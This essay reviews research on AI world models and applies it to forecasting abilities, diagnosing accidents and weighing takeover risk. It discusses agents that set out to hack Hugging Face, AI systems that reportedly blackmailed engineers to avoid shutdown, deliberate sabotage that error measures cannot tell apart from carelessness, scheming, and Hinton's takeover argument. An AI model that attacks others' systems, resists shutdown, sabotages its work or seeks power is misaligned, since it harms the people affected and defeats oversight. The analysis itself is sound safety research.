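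Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian network would work in conditions far outside its training, but they did not test this. They also did not intervene on the activations to check whether the network uses the force. Their setting was also simpler, with one fixed central mass and one time interval.

Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that in the orbit study his team asked only whether models had progressed from prediction to world models so far, not whether they could. Commentators have read more into the study. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *Harvard and MIT Study*, for example, treats it as evidence on whether language models can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

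### Language models as simulators

A language model can also learn to predict an environment directly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to do this for five environments in which an agent types an action and receives a written description of the result. The models learned to produce that description from tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly and correctly indicated whether the agent had completed its task.

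| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen 2.5 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

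The untrained scores partly measure whether a model can guess the expected wording. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13.1% on SciWorld, well below the 40.7% of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. With three examples, GPT-5 scored 49.4%, so a forecaster who had tested it only without examples would have badly underrated it.

Whether a long simulated episode stays true to the real environment matters more than the accuracy of single predictions. In one study, researchers let agents complete tasks inside a trained Qwen simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator had to invent search results. When the simulator received real search results,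 the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

In ALFWorld, the simulator handled unseen room layouts and room types well, but it did worse with unfamiliar behaviour. All its training interactions came from GPT-4o, a fairly competent agent, and weaker agents do things that GPT-4o would not. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. Training instead on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents, not including GPT-4o-mini, raised that ratio to 0.81 and hardly changed the average for the four agents.

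The same network can generalize to new places but not to new behaviour, so asking whether it has a coherent world model is too coarse a question for a forecast. An agent planning something harmful is likely to do unusual things, which a simulator trained on competent, ordinary behaviour will predict least accurately.

The simulators did help agents. In WebShop, an agent cannot undo a purchase, so it simulated the checkout first and bought only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 25.6%. In SciWorld, training agents on 1,000 successful episodes from the simulator worked as well as training them on 1,000 real ones.

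This last result matters for forecasts of dangerous abilities. A forecaster might expect an ability such as attacking industrial equipment to develop slowly because real practice can be slow, expensive or conspicuous. A good simulator would remove part of that delay, but it would have to model the equipment accurately, and training it would require records of many different actions on that equipment.

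### Working out an unfamiliar game

The theorem linking competence to model accuracy also suggests judging a system's world model by what the system can do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026 by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore to find out how each game works, infer the goal and reach it. People can solve every game, but the score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline, not only on how many games they solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

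The best score at the benchmark's release was 0.50%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model remembers between moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model decide which written notes to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and summarises long histories to fit in the model's memory.

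| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score still rose a great deal, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The remaining gain, from 62.7% to 99.9%, came without any change to the model's weights. At the setting with no reasoning, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so its 96.7% probably comes mostly from how the adapter handles the game's history.

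OpenAI had found the same effect with Sol in July. At the time, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of its moves with short notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth.

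The gap between the harnesses means that a low score may reflect a lack of memory rather than a lack of ability. A model that can work out a game's rules still needs somewhere to keep them. This gives forecasters a reason to test a system with the best harness anyone could plausibly build, because a user could supply one after release. There is also a limit to what we can learn from a network's weights, because Astra worked out these games' rules during play, not in training.

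People can inspect some of those rules. On the Standard harness, Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and planned moves in its own compact notation. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the moving patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are explicit world models, so a person could read them and run them on a proposed plan. But the Provider Adapter, which scored higher, preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so it gives an overseer less to read.

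But the games are a narrow test. Their rules are fixed and deterministic, each has a definite goal, and players never have to estimate the probability of a rare event or predict how people will react. A high score shows that a system can build an accurate model of a small closed world from little experience, without having trained on that world. The patchwork view gave little reason to expect this, but a high score does not show that the network's knowledge of the wider world is coherent.

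### Which sceptical forecasts have failed

Sceptics' claims about what language models cannot do have held up worse than their claims about what the models lack internally.

In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that a model trained only on text would never learn this, however large it was. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. In 2023 he argued that language models were bound to fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1% and 5,000 words, this is less than 1%. The formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake. Astra's program for checking its predictions against the game is a counterexample, because it lets the agent notice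 and correct errors.

In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks would need to work with explicit symbols and rules. The title has proved a poor forecast of performance, but Astra's notation and programs lend his argument some support. He did not foresee that a language model would write the notation and programs itself.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve.

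Mitchell's suspicion that networks hold many separate rules is a claim of the second kind, and Vafa and colleagues cite work that found language models doing arithmetic with such a collection of rules. High benchmark scores can't refute her view, because a large enough collection of rules may also score well. But her view implies that models will fail in odd ways when conditions change, as the Othello network did when it confused boards that had the same legal moves.

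The broadest sceptical claim, that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, is still open. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the moment when AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's reply that saturating its benchmark does not prove this. In 2022, Marcus offered to bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. ARC-AGI-3 tests none of the five. LeCun's claim is harder to settle because today's leading systems also use reinforcement learning and tools, so he could say that a success was not the work of a language model alone.

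### What structure adds to a performance trend

On the Standard harness, three successive OpenAI models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. Someone who had seen only the first score could hardly have forecast the third, because a score near zero gives almost no information about how close a system is to succeeding. Evidence about internal structure should help most in such cases, but the structural studies described here did not predict the jump. They mostly concern small networks, and nobody has shown that a measure of world-model quality forecasts what a larger successor will do.

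Suppose a forecaster judges from past trends that the next model has a 30% chance of some dangerous ability that nobody trained. Researchers then find a coherent model of the relevant domain in the current system. If they would find this in 60% of the cases where the ability is coming and 40% of the cases where it isn't, the forecast should rise to about 39%. Suppose instead that they fine-tune the current system on a few examples of a harmless version of the task, and it succeeds. If this would happen in 90% of the cases where the ability is coming and 10% of the cases where it isn't, the forecast should rise from 30% to about 79%. These percentages are invented, but I think the direct test deserves much more weight because it measures the transfer that finding a coherent model is supposed to predict.

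The structure of a system's world model is more useful than an accuracy score for forecasting how the system will fail. Knowing that the Othello network groups boards by their legal moves tells us which boards it will confuse, and Tang and colleagues used the tags in the box task to predict particular wrong answers. Neither prediction could be made from a score such as 99.9% legal moves.

A model's internal structure also matters when an ability is too dangerous to test directly, or when evaluators suspect that the model is deliberately doing badly. A forecaster could then look inside the network for parts of the ability, such as an accurate transition model of a power grid. Finding one would be a reason to restrict the system, but a failed search would be weak reassurance. The probes might have looked for the wrong concepts, and an agent with a good enough memory might work out the rules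 of the grid after encountering it.

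## Accidents caused by a wrong picture of the world

A system can do harm while pursuing exactly the goal its developers intended. This kind of accident happens when the system's representation of the situation is false or inconsistent, and it takes an action that would have been sensible if the representation had been right. Forecasters, however, worry mostly about abilities that a system could put to harmful use.

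Suppose the computer at the dam has to empty the reservoir without hurting anyone, and it uses a camera to monitor the river below. The camera freezes on an image of the river with nobody in it. Children go swimming, the computer opens the gate, and the water sweeps them away. Now suppose the camera works, but the computer's score counts only the water left in the reservoir. The computer opens the gate at the same moment, and the children are swept away again. The first case is an accident, and the second is misalignment, because the computer is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

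A record of the action can't show whether the computer had a wrong picture of the world or wrong values. Suppose opening the gate now is worth 5 points and the true chance that somebody is in the river is 10%. A computer that counts an injury as 100 points of harm should wait, because the expected harm is 10. If the frozen camera picture makes it estimate the chance at 1%, it calculates an expected harm of 1 and opens the gate. A computer that correctly estimates the chance at 10% but counts an injury as only 10 points gets the same result and also opens the gate. Repairing the camera would tell them apart, because the first computer would then wait and the second would not. If the second computer's goal were to hurt swimmers, the repair would make it more dangerous.

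### A good driver with a bad map

A real system's whole picture of a domain may be inconsistent, and good performance can hide this. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated a route for each pair as a list of directions, such as "east, north". They then trained transformers to predict the next direction, without ever showing them a map.

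One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Given new pairs of places, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The first network found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

Checking whether each predicted step is legal is a weak test of a model's internal map. In one version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it stores nothing about the board. The researchers therefore introduced two measures of coherence, based on a classic theorem about formal languages. Both compare the continuations a model allows after two different sequences of steps.

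Suppose the dam's log records only the water released each day, so 0 means the gate stayed shut. The reservoir is empty after the log "0, 4" and also after the log "2".

- **Compression** asks whether a model treats two histories that lead to the same state alike. If it allows "0, 6" to follow the first log and not the second, it has failed. The true rules allow it after neither.
- **Distinction** asks whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. After the log "0" the reservoir holds two units, so the next entry can be 4. After "2" it can't be. A model should draw this difference (recall) and should not draw differences that don't exist (precision).

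| Training routes | Next direction legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest after random changes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wanderings | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compression score of 0.10 means that when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the first network treated them alike only 10% of the time. The linear probe in the third column still identified the intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time. This is another case where information is present but the network doesn't use it consistently.

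The researchers then simulated detours. At each step of a route, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with a random legal one.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% valid | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

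The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes that long would contain at least one. The first network's success rate also fell by about a third, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most routes fail.

The researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions by having it produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and fitting streets to them, adding false streets only when a route required one. The map from the network trained on wanderings had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. When the researchers took correct routes and inserted random mistakes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes in following a good map.

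The same network also handled detours best, so an incoherent map doesn't always cause failure on a nearby task. In these experiments, robustness was more closely related to the distinction scores than to the compression score. The networks trained on shortest routes had seen little except efficient driving, so their training had not prepared them for places an efficient driver would not go.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. The model trained on random games kept playing legally after detours, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. They also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. The language models date from 2024, and the result shows only that a model can score perfectly on a task with an inconsistent picture of it.

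### Searching for the move that breaks the model

Random detours may miss a model's worst weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for them deliberately. They call a model sound if, after every legal sequence of chess moves, the move it chooses next is legal. A single illegal move after a legal sequence is enough to show that a model is not sound.

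Their adversary plays White against the model. At each turn, it tries every legal move and picks the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The researchers trained 24 models of 86 million parameters, varying the games and the training objective, and tested each one from 1,000 openings.

None of the models was sound. The ones trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. If mistakes occurred at random, a model with 99.98% accuracy would make an illegal move in about 1.5% of games with 75 replies. The adversary forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games against a model trained to predict moves from 16 million human games. This rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games,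 even from familiar openings.

The models trained on human games looked sound largely because they steered games back towards familiar positions. Many models trained to predict every legal move, rather than the move a player chose, suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training game. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these models must have depended on something besides the board.

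Balogh and Jelasity also attacked their models using probes that read the board from the activations. When the attack succeeded, the illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. Among the models trained on the largest datasets, the probe's board would have permitted the move in at most about a fifth of cases. They conclude that the boards read by probes have little causal role in most of their models, which seems to conflict with the interventions on Othello-GPT. But their probes read the last layer, where a network has mostly finished choosing its move, while the Othello-GPT interventions changed activations in earlier layers. The result is good evidence against using a last-layer probe to certify that a model follows the rules, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an internal board at all.

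An illegal chess move is harmless, but the experiment matters for accidents because some people will want a publicly available system to fail, and its average performance on ordinary cases does little to limit the failures they can cause.

### Forecasting what a command will do

A world model can cause an accident when an agent relies on it to check a plan. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) studies language models trained to predict what a computer will print after a command. An agent could use such a model to predict what a command would do, and run the command only if the prediction looked safe.

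In one example, an agent runs a script that deletes old files from a working folder. The agent's world model includes a setting that names the folder, as there would be on the servers where such scripts usually run. The setting is missing on the agent's own machine, so the command deletes system files. The agent's goal was to tidy up, but its forecast was wrong about one fact.

The researchers defined seven categories of short programs whose output should be hard to predict, had a free language model generate 100 programs for each, and ran all 700 in a sealed environment to get their actual outputs. They tested Qwen-AgentWorld (35 billion parameters) and Meta's Code World Model (32 billion). The table shows how often each model predicted the output exactly.

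| What makes the program hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on outside conditions, such as the network or the clock | 5% | 11% |
| Its output is very long | 25% | 16% |
| Its result depends on chance or on which process finishes first | 31% | 9% |
| It depends on details of the installed software | 41% | 9% |
| It takes a lot of computation | 48% | 31% |
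| It resembles a familiar program but behaves differently | 91% | 31% |
| It contains text addressed to the model | 96% | 55% |
| All programs | 48% | 23% |

The paper's failure rate of "up to 95%" comes from the first row. It should be read with care, because a forecast that got the time wrong by a second would count as a failure, and nobody can predict a random number. The researchers also chose the categories to find the worst cases. Predicting whether a program will end normally is easier, and Qwen-AgentWorld was right about this 91% of the time.

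On that easier question, it tended to err in the dangerous direction. It was right about 97% of the programs that ended normally, but only 49% of those that exhausted the time or memory limit, and 4 of the 13 that ended with an error. The researchers also reran the programs that need a lot of computation, with a one-hour limit, and both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. The Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of these programs, although 21% of them had not finished after an hour. These models tend to predict that everything will go well, which makes them less useful to an overseer who consults a forecast to find the exceptions.

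Some of these errors, including those caused by long outputs and misleading code, will probably shrink as models improve. Others will remain, because no program can work out the running time of every other program, and a model can't learn from training whether a particular server is working at this moment. The researchers knew of no publicly available agent that yet relied on such a model, so they found a weakness in a proposed safeguard before it had caused accidents.

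The theorem on general agents gives limited reassurance here, because even a very competent agent may still not have learned the probability of a rare event, and deleting system files is both rare and irreversible.

### Do failures come from bad aims or from disorder?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that AI systems might fail mainly by being a "hot mess". He asked some people to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. He reported that the entities that seemed smarter also seemed less coherent, and inferred that building very capable AI was unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal.

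Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tried to measure this in AI models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a score near 1 means its wrong answers are inconsistent. The paper that uses this measure associates bias with misalignment and variance with industrial accidents.

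The tests covered the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about risky behaviour. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had no uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

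In a further experiment, they trained networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The study's original announcement gave an example of what this might lead to, in which an AI system intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

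Critics objected to the step from variance to accidents. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, argues that "incoherence" as a technical term has little to do with ordinary incoherence. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error would count as incoherent, yet this would not stop it from pursuing a goal contrary to ours. He adds that a small network in the walking experiment misses its target because it lacks ability, so the miss is no sign of a different goal.

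One of the study's authors replied in the discussion of RobertM's post that the word had caused confusion, and the team revised its announcement. He defended the main claim, arguing that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but put no real pressure on how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. He said a system that schemed would reliably bring about the same unwanted outcome, so its errors would show up as bias.

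That defence holds only if the system schemes every time. Take a single test that a program either passes or fails, and suppose a model fails it in a fraction q of its attempts. Its average score is 1 − q, so the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q), and the error is q. Error-incoherence is then

q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q

A model that deliberately sabotages 1% of its attempts scores 0.99, the same as one that makes careless mistakes in 1% of them. The measure shows how often the same thing goes wrong on the same task, but not why.

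A fixed false picture of the world produces systematic failures, which are easy to mistake for the pursuit of a wrong goal. The taxi researchers always took the network's most probable direction, so a network interrupted at the same corner would fail in the same way every time. All of that error would count as bias, though the network is presumably not trying to get lost.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the finding about long reasoning may come from the questions used. On many of them, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long chain could support any of them. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning, whichever model was tested. The hot mess paper does establish that these models' errors were less repeatable on long tasks, but that is very weak evidence about what a much more capable system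 would want.

### When agents attack a real target

The causes of agents' conduct during tests are also hard to diagnose, and the stakes are higher. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and some got it from other agents. Independent mistakes can't explain why so many agents chose the same target. But one agent's mistake might have spread, and agents built on the same network would tend to share any false belief it had.

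Three explanations would fit agreement on that scale. The agents might have believed the site was part of an exercise, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. They might have known the site was somebody else's property and disregarded that. Or they might have wanted to harm the site, or wanted something that required harming it. Their goal of breaking in doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent can also acquire that goal while it believes it is playing a game.

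Investigators would have to establish how the agents represented the target before they acted. Written reasoning that describes the target as simulated would support an honest mistake, though such reasoning can be incomplete. Agents that saw clear signs of a real organisation and carried on would be harder to excuse. Concealment would also count against an honest mistake, unless the agents understood hiding to be part of the exercise. The most informative experiment would be to repeat the task in a sealed copy of the environment, with the agents told truthfully which systems belonged to outsiders and were off limits. If they then left those systems alone, a false belief probably explains much of the original conduct. Agents might also behave well because they suspected a test, so investigators would need to check the result against the agents' activations.

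### Matching the remedy to the cause

Failures that look alike may need different repairs. The forum post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that read a warning but lost track of it, an agent that never looked for one, and an agent that understood the danger and went ahead. It suggests repeating the warning just before the decision, then offering the agent a chance to ask for information. Failures that continue after both steps would point to the agent's values. The author expects few of these but has not tested the proposal.

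This extends the repair of the frozen camera to cases where several things may be wrong, and the studies above add two more.

| Cause of the failure | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a current fact | It acts well once it has the fact | Live readings, and a check before irreversible steps |
| The agent has lost track of a fact | It acts well after a reminder | Reminders, shorter tasks |
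| Its model of the domain is inconsistent | It fails after detours or adversarial sequences | More varied training data, and tests designed to break it |
| Its errors are random | Repeated attempts give different results | Several attempts, compared before anything happens |
| It is indifferent to the harm or wants it | It does the same thing with correct information | A different training objective, and less access |

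The evidence that varied training data helps is fairly good, since the network trained on random routes still worked after detours that made the others fail. Averaging repeated answers also helps, but it doesn't remove bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. If variance made up 0.6 of a model's error and bias 0.4, averaging ten answers would reduce the total from 1 to 0.46, and more answers could never bring it below 0.4. Before an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as opening a floodgate, it can average ten forecasts of the result. Imgrund and colleagues recommend repeating forecasts for programs whose results depend on chance. They also recommend giving the world model details of the machine it is simulating, and getting facts such as the date or the state of the network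 from the real system.

All of these repairs are meant for an agent that has the right goal. If the agent wanted to flood the village, better readings and a more coherent model would help it do so at the worst moment. An investigator who mistakes misalignment for an accident may therefore make the next incident worse. Mistaking an accident for misalignment mostly wastes time, because retraining the goal doesn't fix the frozen camera.

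Limits on what an agent can do help in either case. Imgrund and colleagues advise developers to treat both the agent and its world model as untrusted, and to cap the time, memory and text that each can use. At the dam, a mechanical stop could prevent the gate from releasing more than four units a day, whatever the computer's world model or goals. But the stop would also prevent a computer with good goals from emptying the reservoir quickly before a storm.

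## Why the same findings are cited for and against catastrophic risk

Suppose engineers discover that the computer running a dam has an accurate model of the whole valley, including the people in it. One villager is relieved because the computer will be able to tell when children are in the river. Another is alarmed because the computer could use the same model to flood the village if that were its goal. If the engineers instead find that the model is poor, one villager says the computer could never carry out a plot, and another says it shouldn't be running a dam.

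Researchers react differently to the same evidence about AI systems' world models. Each reaction depends on a further premise about what goals the systems have, what people can correct, or where people will use the systems, and the evidence doesn't establish that premise.

### Understanding as a danger

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, says that two things made him realise how dangerous AI was. One of them, as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him, was that chatbots understood why a joke was funny. This had always been his test of real understanding. His argument, pieced together from talks and interviews, goes roughly like this:

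1. Language models understand what people say to them.
2. Digital systems can scale up in ways that brains cannot, so they will soon be much smarter than people.
3. Systems with goals will try to preserve themselves and gain power, because both help with almost any goal.
4. Nobody knows how less intelligent beings could control much more intelligent ones.
5. So there is a serious chance that AI systems will take over.

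Hinton cited the scaling advantages when he began warning about AI in 2023, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. In June 2026 he predicted that much smarter systems would arrive soon, Lichtenberg reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (2026). He puts the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20%, but Fortune quotes him calling this a "wild guess".

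Findings about world models support the claim that models understand, and perhaps part of the claim about future ability. The conclusion also needs the premise about power. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton supports this premise by pointing to AI systems that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. A system that does this has some idea of what the engineer fears, but the blackmail doesn't show that it has a lasting aim. A network trained on human stories may write a threat where a character in one would.

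In the abstract of his talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton asks why the public isn't more frightened of an AI takeover, and turns to the "crazy idea" that language models are just stochastic parrots, which recombine phrases without understanding them. Refuting that idea removes one reason not to worry, but a system can understand a great deal without having any goals. Hinton also believes that today's systems are conscious, partly because researchers describe them as "aware" of being tested. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports the objection that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. Hinton's argument about takeover doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

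Yoshua Bengio's worry in 2023 relied on a different extra premise, that people will misuse the technology. According to Fortune (2023), he said that the latest models could pass for human in conversation, at least on the surface, and his main concern was their use for cyberattacks, disinformation and destabilising democracies. Convincing imitation is enough for some of these uses, even without a world model. His later "Scientist AI" proposal treats an accurate world model as a safeguard, provided that it has no goals.

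### Understanding as a reason for hope

Older arguments about AI risk often involved a machine that followed a badly specified goal too literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told a story about a genie. When somebody wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, the genie throws her out of it. His colleague Nate Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made this failure look less likely:

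1. MIRI's researchers thought it would be hard to write down human values in a form that a machine could use.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and it does so in answers that people can read.
3. GPT-4 also generally carries out instructions as the user meant them.
4. So aligning AI with human values is easier than those researchers thought.

Barnett distinguishes answering questions about our values, as GPT-4 does, from merely understanding them, because a system that only understood them might lie or keep silent. At the dam, engineers could ask a language model whether a release of six units is acceptable while children are swimming, and use its answer in place of the line of code that computes the score. Barnett claims that GPT-4 supplies a usable score, which is part of what the dam's designers need, but not that it cares about the children.

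However, a language model's answers would have to remain reliable when a powerful planner searched for plans that score well. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that language models can judge the consequences people describe to them, but argues that, like people, they could not foresee all the consequences of a superhuman system's plan. The planner could therefore exploit the language model's mistakes, as planners exploit errors in a world model.

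Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further than Barnett in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their argument about values can be set out as follows:

1. Nearly everyone in a society shares its basic values, and children learn them within a few years, so the values can't be very complex.
2. A network will therefore learn them early and can easily come to base its decisions on them.
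3. Developers can adjust every weight in a network by gradient descent, which would dismantle the circuitry for a secret plot and use it to improve performance.
4. So AI systems will be aligned before they are capable enough to destroy civilisation, and each generation can help to control the next.

Evidence that networks converge on human-like concepts would support the claim about early learning, but that evidence is mixed. In the third premise, Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes". Pope says this means only that training works better with access to the weights, even if nobody understands them, but readers often take it to mean that people can inspect a network's thoughts.

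The hope of reading a model's thoughts is therefore a separate argument that depends on probes and similar tools. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Soares agrees that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but he thinks interpretability research is too slow. He also expects people to learn from it how to build more capable systems before they learn how to align any.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

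The main reply to both hopeful arguments is that knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. Soares says that nobody disputed that AI could work out what humans want, and that the hard part is making it care. Similarly, people know that evolution favoured whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, but that knowledge doesn't stop them from using birth control.

He also imagines an AI trained on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons just as von Neumann did. It might use that reasoning to conclude that it isn't human, and that it should work out its own motives before helping the people who made it. The same reasoning would lead to different actions in a mind with different motives.

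Pope answers that this misses his point, which is about the order in which networks learn things. If values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, a network should acquire them as motives before it becomes dangerous. He also rejects the comparison with evolution, because natural selection and gradient descent work differently and he sees no reason to expect the same result from both. Barnett grants that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but considers this less plausible after spending dozens of hours testing its moral reasoning on unusual cases.

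I think Pope has identified the right question, but the evidence doesn't yet answer it. Belrose and Pope point out that language models can already judge complicated actions morally. This is evidence that the models have moral knowledge, which Soares concedes. Belrose and Pope need evidence that the same knowledge controls what a system does.

Researchers could test whether an agent's representation of harm to people makes it avoid causing harm by intervening on that representation. A change in the agent's choices wouldn't be enough evidence, since a blackmailer's choices also depend on what the victim cares about. The representation would have to make the agent avoid harm in many situations, including ones where it expected nobody to notice.

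The order of learning also matters less if later training can replace what the network learned first. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that there is no reason to expect gradient descent to preserve old goals when it builds a more general problem-solver. This repeats the mesa-optimizer argument and relies on the same unproven premises.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes makes a narrower objection. Pope and Belrose's essay uses the properties of language models as evidence about future systems, so its argument applies only if developers continue to train AI mainly by having it predict human text and then fine-tuning it. Byrnes expects a different method to replace this one. He would worry even if alignment were technically easy, because some people will deliberately build AI that pursues a goal ruthlessly, to make money, win a war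 or just see what happens.

### Poor world models and remote catastrophes

Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts. He compares language models unfavourably with house cats:

1. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and some ability to plan, and language models have none of these.
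2. A system would need them to threaten humanity.
3. Nobody yet has even "a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a cat.
4. So it is too early to worry about controlling machines smarter than people.

Later systems' performance on unfamiliar games has undermined LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning. His argument could still hold, but he would have to show that every route to catastrophe requires abilities that language models lack. Breaking into a computer or deceiving an official, for example, doesn't require a cat's ability to jump between window ledges.

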